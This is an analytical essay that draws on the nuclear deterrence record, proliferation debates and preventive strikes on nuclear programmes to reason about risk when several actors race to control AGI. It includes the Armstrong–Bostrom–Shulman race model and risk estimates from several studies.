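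Years, like dyad-years from the same rivalry, are not independent. A frightening crisis may make leaders more careful for a decade, and a fault in a warning system can go unnoticed through many quiet years before it matters in a tense one. Seventy-seven years therefore contain fewer separate tests of deterrence than the formula assumes, possibly only one for each serious crisis.

### Would anyone be left to see a worse record?

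Everyone who studies the nuclear record lives on a planet that survived, and this may distort what they can learn from it. If 1,000 planets each faced a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war for 77 years, and any such war killed everyone, about 460 planets would survive. Historians on all of them would report that there had been no nuclear war. If the annual risk were 3 per cent, only about 96 planets would survive, but their historians would report the same thing.

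If only survivors can look back, they will find a clean record whatever the risk was, so they can't use it to judge whether the risk was high. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that what people observe depends partly on the conditions they need to observe anything. One reply is that being alive is itself evidence of low risk, since more planets survive when the risk is low. Philosophers disagree about whether observers may reason this way about their own existence.

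A simpler objection is that most nuclear wars would leave survivors, who would know that deterrence had failed. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan kills up to a billion people, mostly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. About seven in eight people would survive. If the risk were 1 per cent a year and every nuclear war did that much damage, 46 per cent of the planets would have had no nuclear war after 77 years. Those planets would hold 49 per cent of the people alive, so the distortion would be tiny. If only one person in ten survived each war, they would hold about 90 per cent, and a clean record would again be very weak evidence about the risk.

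Selection effects are therefore a reason for caution about the rate of wars that nearly wipe out humanity, but they give little reason to ignore the absence of smaller nuclear wars. They also don't hide near misses in the same way, since people survive false alarms that don't lead to war. This is one reason to estimate risk from the steps that lead to war as well as from the number of wars.

### Estimates of the annual risk

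Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until one crashed in 2000. Its tyres had failed far more often than those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash. Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear crises and near misses, and estimates the risk of major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

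Hellman's main argument for his figure of 1 per cent a year is fairly rough. He thinks 10 per cent is too high, because there has been no nuclear war in 66 years. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before the danger became substantial. With one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include 15, and he doubts that the world would survive them all.

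The estimated annual risk depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds give a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year, if war would have meant nuclear war, and Bundy's give 0.015 per cent. Hellman's estimates of such odds can be weakly supported. He suggests a 25 per cent chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo, reasoning that one of the two officers involved wanted to, but one argument between two officers can't establish a frequency.

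Barrett and colleagues modelled only inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would cause such a war, and gave each event a range of probabilities. American systems recorded between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, and either none or two a year at the second level. They then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times.

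The preprint's average estimate is 2 per cent a year and its median is 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the chance that a leader would launch in response to a serious false alarm. Barrett and colleagues know of only one such alarm that led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russian radar mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one alarm and no launch, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three, which reflects the starting assumption much more than any evidence about leaders.

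The model also shows why near misses are ambiguous evidence. More false alarms mean more chances for a fatal mistake, but each one that officers dismiss is evidence that they would dismiss others. In the model, cutting the rate of false alarms therefore reduces the risk by less than one would expect, because fewer harmless alarms leave more doubt about how officers respond to false alarms.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the Open Nuclear Network, asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Respondents typically spent about nine hours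 on two questionnaires and explained their answers in writing.

The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Half of the experts gave estimates between 1 and 18.5 per cent. The median in a separate sample of 401 members of the public was 10 per cent.

| Source | Event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues, main case | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 0.9% (median) |
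| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 0.3% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The last two figures spread the survey's medians evenly over the years to 2045. The survey covers every nuclear rivalry, whereas the model covers one route to war between one pair of states. The experts' annual figure should therefore be higher than the model's, unless most inadvertent wars would kill fewer than 10 million people. It is lower, so the experts evidently think a false alarm is less likely to lead to war than the model implies.

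Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions that resolve within months, so nobody knows how well they judge a risk over two decades. The experts were partly self-selected, since the researchers emailed 514 and 110 finished the first questionnaire. People who gave low estimates often cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945, so the survey is not independent of the record. Even skilled forecasters can disagree widely. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

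If the superforecasters' annual figure had applied since 1949, a clean record would have been about 96 per cent likely and would have needed hardly any luck. If Hellman's had applied, nuclear war would have been slightly more likely than not. Over the next 50 years, the two figures imply a 2.5 per cent and a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe respectively. A group of AGI controllers exactly as stable as the nuclear powers might therefore be quite safe, or might have a more than one-in-three chance of disaster in that time.

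## Is a small number of rivals safer than a large one?

These risk estimates are for a world with nine nuclear states, and the danger might be quite different with two or twenty. The number of rivals matters for AI because nobody knows how many actors will control AGI, and governments could still influence that number by merging projects or breaking them up.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

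*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) made the best-known case that more nuclear states could mean fewer wars. The case rests on Waltz's view that the threat of losing a few cities is enough to deter a state. At the time, more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syrians in three. He expected weak states to be especially careful, and noted that even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the usual examples of reckless rulers, had backed down when foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power.

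Waltz preferred a slow spread of nuclear weapons to a rapid one because states need time to learn what the weapons can and cannot do for them. He did not want governments to hand them out. He also thought two great powers were safer than several. When there are only two, each knows who its enemy is and relies mainly on its own forces, which are fairly easy to measure. Among three or more, allies can change sides, so governments have to guess how strong each coalition will be.

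These views are consistent because Waltz thought a few bombs did not make a state a great power. New nuclear states would remain far weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union, so the world would still have two great powers. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect stability if five equally strong AGI controllers appear within a few years. It is also mostly untested for larger numbers of nuclear states. He counted seven in 1980 and imagined as many as 18 someday, but there are still only nine.

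In his reply, *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan lists three conditions for stable deterrence. No state may attack while a rival is still building its arsenal, enough weapons must survive an attack, and nobody may launch by accident or without orders. Waltz expects governments to meet these conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan again doubts the organisations involved, because they follow routines and look for trouble where they have found it before. He considers the United States a hard test for his theory because it has professional armed forces and strong civilian control, but he still finds these problems there.

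Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, writes that senior American officers kept recommending a preventive attack on the Soviet Union for years after the Truman administration rejected the idea in 1950. He describes a similar case in India, where the army began an exercise near Pakistan in late 1986 with about 250,000 troops. According to a close associate, the army chief hoped to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme, and another general later wrote that the prime minister had not known.

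Helping new nuclear states with safety may not solve this. Sagan favours sharing technology that protects weapons against theft and accidents, but he worries that governments might then feel safe keeping large arsenals on high alert. He would rather they kept few weapons and stored the parts separately.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is a little harsh on Waltz, who accepted that someone might use a nuclear weapon one day. He thought that if a weak state did, the world would not end and the great powers would probably stay out. So they disagree partly about how bad a failure would be. This could matter for AI because an accident with a very capable system might spread beyond the country that caused it.

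The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito took up this question in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), and in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996) they warned that most models could not answer it. Suppose two nuclear states each have a 1 per cent chance of deliberately starting a nuclear war in a given year, for a total of about 2 per cent. A third state then acquires nuclear weapons, and all three become more cautious. The total falls only if each state's chance drops below two-thirds of 1 per cent. At 0.7 per cent each, three states are still more dangerous than two. The answer therefore depends on how much more cautious governments become.

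Brito and Intriligator suspected that accidents and other inadvertent acts matter more than deliberate war. This favours Sagan, because an accident can happen in any new arsenal, even if its owner has no enemies.

### Counting pairs

A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, three form three, and nine form 36, so the number of possible quarrels grows much faster than the number of states. The table assumes, for illustration, that each pair has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year.

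| Nuclear states | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.5% |

The figure for nine states is misleading, mainly because only about six of the 36 pairs are serious rivals. Counting only those six, the same assumption gives 0.6 per cent a year. A tenth state would add nine pairs, but these might include no rivalries or two very bad ones.

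Alliances also mean that the pairs are not independent. Russia forms a pair with each of the United States, Britain and France, but those three are NATO allies, so a war with one would probably be a war with all. This reduces the number of separate ways a war could start, but makes any war that does start more likely to be large. Waltz saw an advantage in this, because a Soviet leader planning a move in Europe had to worry that any of three nuclear powers might respond.

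A larger number of nuclear states also makes it harder to identify an attacker. A state with one nuclear rival would know who had launched a nuclear attack on it, but a state with eight would have eight suspects. Waltz thought this uncertainty would restrain weak states, since a nuclear-armed Libya might be punished for another state's anonymous attack. But the same reasoning means that a state could destroy an innocent rival, so it doesn't support having more nuclear states.

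A better estimate would go through the ways each rivalry could lead to war. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) built such a model in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, but did not put numbers in it because that would take far more analysis than one paper allows.

### The United States, Russia and China

Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal arsenals. But if three rivals all have weapons, at most one can have as many as the other two combined. If A has at least as many as B and C together, and B has at least as many as A and C together, then C must have none.

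By SIPRI's figures for January 2026, Russia had a stockpile of 4,400 warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620. To match Russia and China combined, the United States would need 5,020. If Russia then built up to 5,020 to keep level, the United States would need 5,640, and each further round would add another 620. China would then face an American arsenal about nine times the size of its own without having added a warhead. Any Chinese buildup would make each round larger, and in December 2025 the US Defense Department expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

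Weapons meant for one rival frightened another during the Cold War too. Waltz recalls that the Soviet Union justified many of its medium-range missiles by pointing to China. Those missiles could also reach Western Europe, so some NATO governments wanted new American missiles there, which worried Soviet leaders. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a $5 billion missile defence against China. Waltz thought the Soviet Union might have responded with further efforts of its own if the United States had persisted. Russia and China can each similarly see the Golden Dome missile defence, which President Trump announced in 2025, as a threat to their ability to retaliate.

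Waltz answered that a state does not need to match its rivals' forces. It needs only a second-strike capability against each rival, and in his day the United States had more than enough weapons for that. One study he cites found that about 6,400 American warheads would survive the best Soviet attack of the mid-1980s, when 1,000 warheads on about six submarines could destroy some 75 per cent of Soviet industrial targets. A force that size could deter both Moscow and Beijing without growing.

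A third nuclear power poses few new problems for governments that want only to retaliate against cities and factories, although a joint attack by two rivals would be a real difficulty even for them. But American and Russian planners have also wanted to destroy the other side's weapons, and every missile China builds adds a target to an American plan of that kind. The three-power problem is therefore largely a result of strategy. A third power can also encourage restraint, because if two of the three destroyed each other, the third would dominate whatever was left.

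### How many AI rivals are there?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all train AI models at or near the frontier. At least four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, are close enough to count as competitors. That makes nine developers and 36 pairs of rivals, the same as for the nuclear states, but the count depends on how far behind a company can be and still matter. The leader has also changed several times since 2023, and different tests often rank different companies first.

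Only two governments have authority over these nine companies. The relevant number of rivals for attacks on data centres is probably two, since Washington would not let OpenAI attack Google. The coexistence claim is mostly about these two governments. But any of the companies might release a dangerous system to stay ahead, so the number of rivals that could cause an accident is closer to nine.

### A model of the race

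Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

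A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A company may know its budget and staff, for example, without knowing how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

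The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e × n). It rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls when differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

The result changes if every team can see every other team's capability. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is enmity. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can be no safer than that without being overtaken. If the advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. With more teams, the runner-up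 is more likely to be close behind.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win anyway, and only weak teams take risks. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with e = 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
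| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, except in the middle row with μ = 10, where going from two teams to five lowers it. A disaster there requires a weak winner, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Ignorance is safest throughout, which complicates the case for transparency between AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. If a small advantage only improves the odds of winning, openness can be safer than each state knowing only its own position, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, though those that discover they are close will still cut safety drastically.

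Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. But in the simplest case the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (e × n), so merging helps only if enmity rises by a smaller factor than the number of teams falls. With μ at 1, nine companies with a mutual enmity of 0.2 face about a 44 per cent chance of disaster. If the US and Chinese governments merged them into two national projects that regarded each other's success as a catastrophe, n would fall to 2 but e would rise to 1, and the chance would be 50 per cent.

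All these percentages come from an extremely simple model in which every team dislikes every other equally and the race happens once. They show the direction of each factor's effect, but they are not forecasts.

### Close rivals and distant ones

How closely matched the rivals are may matter as much as how many there are. Hatz reports that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of two states by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. But this finding depends on how hostile the states are. In the model, a state can wait until it understands a technology better before deploying it. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version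 while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

This makes it hard to say whether a longer lead over China would make the United States safer. The race might calm down if the lead were so long that China saw no chance of winning, but a lead short enough to leave China some hope could be the most dangerous of all.

Rivals could also bargain over the gap between them. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap is moderate. Presumably a laggard that is close behind would rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

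### A single controller

A single AGI controller would have no rival to fear or race against. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it would have no reason to skimp on safety, so the chance of disaster would be zero. That figure covers only accidents, because the model assumes that any project that works is a success, whatever its owner does with it.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki at the start of that period. It was already at war and did not go on to conquer the world, so the period does not show that a monopolist will do whatever it likes. But Waltz, who thought nuclear blackmail rarely works, made an exception for a state with a monopoly. He suggested that President Truman's threats may have helped to get Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946.

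One controller and two controllers therefore pose different dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sole controller has a 30 per cent chance of seriously abusing its power and no chance of causing an accident. With two controllers, suppose the chance of abuse falls to 10 per cent, because each can resist the other, but there is a separate 10 per cent chance of war or a disastrous accident. If all these outcomes are equally bad, two controllers are safer, because the total risk is 20 per cent rather than 30. If the chance of war or accident were 25 per cent instead, the total would be 35 per cent and one controller would be safer.

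Even without a rival, a legislature, courts or independent inspectors might restrain a sole AGI controller. Sagan proposed a similar remedy for dangerous military organisations, civilian control with checks and balances inside the state. But these institutions would have to be able to stop the controller after it had become the most powerful organisation in the country, with no outside rival to help them.

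## When did states attack a rival's nuclear programme, and when did they hold back?

Mutual deterrence cannot protect a state that is still building its first bombs. A stronger rival can attack it in relative safety, and knows that this may not last. An attack to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later is preventive, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. These early years are the part of the nuclear record relevant to the prevention claim.

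### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb, partly because it had very few weapons. Declassified government figures put the stockpile at nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), the report concluded that the attacks would not much weaken the Soviet public's will to fight and might even strengthen it.

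American planners also believed that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union therefore had a deterrent of sorts before it had a bomb, because the United States might have lost its allies on the continent if it attacked. The United States also needed other countries' help to carry out an attack, since its first war plan, from 1946, relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India.

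American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the following month. A government that believes it has four more years has little reason to start a war immediately. Most Americans also disliked the idea of striking first, and Gentile thinks this led officials to argue for it cryptically.

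Some argued for preventive war anyway. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie called for one fought largely with nuclear weapons. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the Bikini atomic tests, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that the United States be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the decision political, so they put the paragraphs on preventive war in brackets when they sent the report to President Truman.

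The most public American calls for preventive war against the Soviet Union came in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended but while the Soviet arsenal was still tiny. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, said he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and the air force chief removed him from his post.

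Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the arguments for and against war with the Soviet Union. The argument for war was that America's effective lead would only shrink, because a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy American industrial centres however many more bombs the United States built. The argument against it was that Anderson could bomb factories but not the weapons already made and hidden, which Time guessed numbered between 10 and 60 (later estimates put the number at about five). The Red Army would meanwhile take Western Europe, which Time thought was worth more to Moscow than everything the United States could destroy from the air.

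Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile accepts that Truman rejected preventive war, but thinks he later attributed the idea of deterrence to a period when American planners were mainly concerned with winning. The years of American nuclear monopoly are therefore rather weak evidence that a leader will tolerate a rising rival. A president with several hundred bombs, good maps of the Soviet programme and no Soviet army near his allies might have chosen differently.

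### Why a promise is not enough

Moscow could have promised never to use its future bombs against the United States, but Anderson would have had no reason to believe it. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, because nothing will force it to keep the promise once it has that power. This problem can cause a war even when both sides know each other's strength and would prefer a deal.

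In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the stronger state has a 90 per cent chance of winning and taking the whole 200, and each side loses 10 from the war. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to the stronger state. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year the rival will have the bomb and a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so it can insist on at least 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, leaving the stronger state at most 50. Waiting is therefore worth at most 150, so the stronger state attacks.

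Both states would do better than in a war if the rival took nothing this year and only 25 next year. The stronger state would get 175, and the rival would get 25 instead of the 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 it would get from war. But next year the rival can get 50, so it will have no reason to settle for 25, and the stronger state can foresee this.

The result depends on how far power will shift. If the bomb raised the rival's chance of winning only to 30 per cent, the rival could insist on no more than 20 next year. Waiting would be worth up to 180, and the stronger state would not attack. The result also depends on today's balance of power. *Unfair fights*, a study that builds on bargaining models like Fearon's, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal, and that a rival approaching parity is less of a danger than scholars have long assumed. In the example,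 if the stronger state had only a 60 per cent chance of winning today, fighting now would be worth 110, well below 150.

### When an attack is worth its cost

Governments do not know whether a rival would ever use a nuclear weapon, or whether bombing a few buildings would stop it from building one. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear-armed rival would impose a loss of 100 with probability 0.2, an expected loss of 20. An attack with a 0.5 chance of keeping the rival from getting the weapon reduces that expected loss by 10. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the expected losses from the attack itself, including any retaliation, are less than 10.

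Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

| Change to the example | Most that an attack is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The attack has a 0.8 chance of working | 16 |
| There is only a 0.5 chance that the rival is building a bomb | 5 |
| A failed attack angers the rival and raises the probability of loss to 0.3 | 5 |
| A failed attack raises it to 0.4 | 0 |
| Success only delays the bomb, removing 2 years of a risk spread evenly over 20 | 1 |

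The last row weakens the case for attacking the most. A raid that destroys all its targets may still achieve very little if the rival can rebuild within two years, unless the attacker can easily repeat the raid or expects something else to change in the meantime.

### How often states have attacked

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. American aircraft hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 but missed some that the United States did not know about.

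Fuhrmann also describes about seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered such an attack but held back. For example, Egypt considered attacking Israel in 1967, the Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa in the 1970s, and India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other in the 1980s. A state can remain at risk of attack for some time after it builds its first bomb, as Soviet threats against China showed in 1969. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona, but they landed far from it.

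The number of attacks on nuclear programmes depends on what counts as an attack. Doreen Horschig, writing in Lawfare, identifies 70 since 1942 because she includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks as well as air strikes. Assassination is the most common method on her list.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines all the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a rival's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either if they had previously fought a violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged widely. The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Another team got the same numbers when it re-ran the original data and code, which rules out a slip in the calculation.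 The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.87 to 4.82.

The two researchers later examined 16 attacks carried out between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers often missed their targets or lacked good intelligence. The successful raids came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the least evidence of a threat and the weakest case in international law.

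### From China to Iran

The six cases below range from a decision not to attack to open war. The hardest thing to establish is how much an attack delayed a programme, because nobody can observe how fast the programme would have advanced otherwise.

| Case | Destroyed or damaged | Delay | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Nothing | None | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Disputed | Secret weapons programme |
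| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | One unfinished reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site, did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months, perhaps a year or two | Replaced the machines |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three main sites, badly | Estimates from a few months to two years | Missile attacks, end of normal inspections |
| Iran, 2026 war | Nuclear sites hit again, full extent unverified | Unknown | Attacks around the Gulf, inspectors still shut out |

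President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent it. Fuhrmann reports that Kennedy's officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. American intelligence had just judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, but China tested in October. The two countries have not fought a war since, though this one favourable outcome does not show that Kennedy's fear was unreasonable.

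Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin claimed that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made three, four or five bombs. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. France had supplied it for civilian use, and the IAEA was inspecting it.

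The evidence from Iraqi sources is worse for Begin's case. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* concludes that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Israel destroyed the reactor but may have made the outcome it was trying to prevent more likely.

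Syria is the best case for preventive attack. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al Kibar that North Korea had helped build and that was not yet running. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and there is no public evidence that it resumed the programme. Israel did not acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria had only one important site and depended on foreign help, so it could not easily recover.

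Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. It killed nobody, and neither government had to admit to it. Iran replaced the centrifuges and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

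Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some perhaps secret, and had the engineers to rebuild. In 2024, however, Israel and Iran bombarded each other twice. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

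President Trump claimed the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. His officials later said they had set the programme back by about two years, while a leaked American military assessment put the delay at a few months. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes.

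The United States and Israel started a second war on 28 February 2026, and Trump has insisted that its purpose was to stop an Iranian bomb. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that later ones hit nuclear facilities again. A second campaign only eight months later suggests that the attacks of 2025 had not caused a long and certain delay. The worst fighting ended in April, but in mid-November Iran was still launching drones towards Bahrain and American aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

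Nobody outside Iran can verify what remains of its nuclear programme. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the 2025 war. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said most people believe the uranium is still near Isfahan. In October 2026 he also saw no sign that Iran was repairing the bombed sites. Iran may have stopped, or it may be working somewhere else. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*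 warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Why governments held back

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that concern about foreign condemnation made no visible difference either. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that fear of the consequences explains restraint, and with accounts of particular decisions, including Fuhrmann's own. He writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because the military consequences looked too severe. In the early 1980s the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fear of condemnation was among the reasons India held back that decade. The statistics and the cases may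 be compatible, because the dataset counts serious consideration along with attacks, and so can include states that considered attacking but held back for fear of the consequences.

The United States and Israel made different decisions about the same Syrian reactor. Israel first asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning, and he refused. Israel, which bordered Syria and had fought several wars with it, then bombed the reactor itself. The two governments probably decided differently because Israel feared a Syrian bomb more than the United States did.

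Leaders unsure of a rival's progress have sometimes held back and sometimes attacked. American intelligence expected the Soviet and Chinese bombs later than they came, which made waiting look safer than it was. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that turned out no longer to exist. Doubt seems to encourage restraint when leaders think they have time, but much less when they have already decided that the rival is dangerous.

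Governments have also held back because they thought something else might delay the programme for longer. In 1994 William Perry, the American defence secretary, was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme. The United States instead made a deal that froze plutonium production at Yongbyon until 2002. The agreement failed, since North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but the eight-year freeze was longer than any estimate of how long the 2025 strikes delayed Iran's programme.

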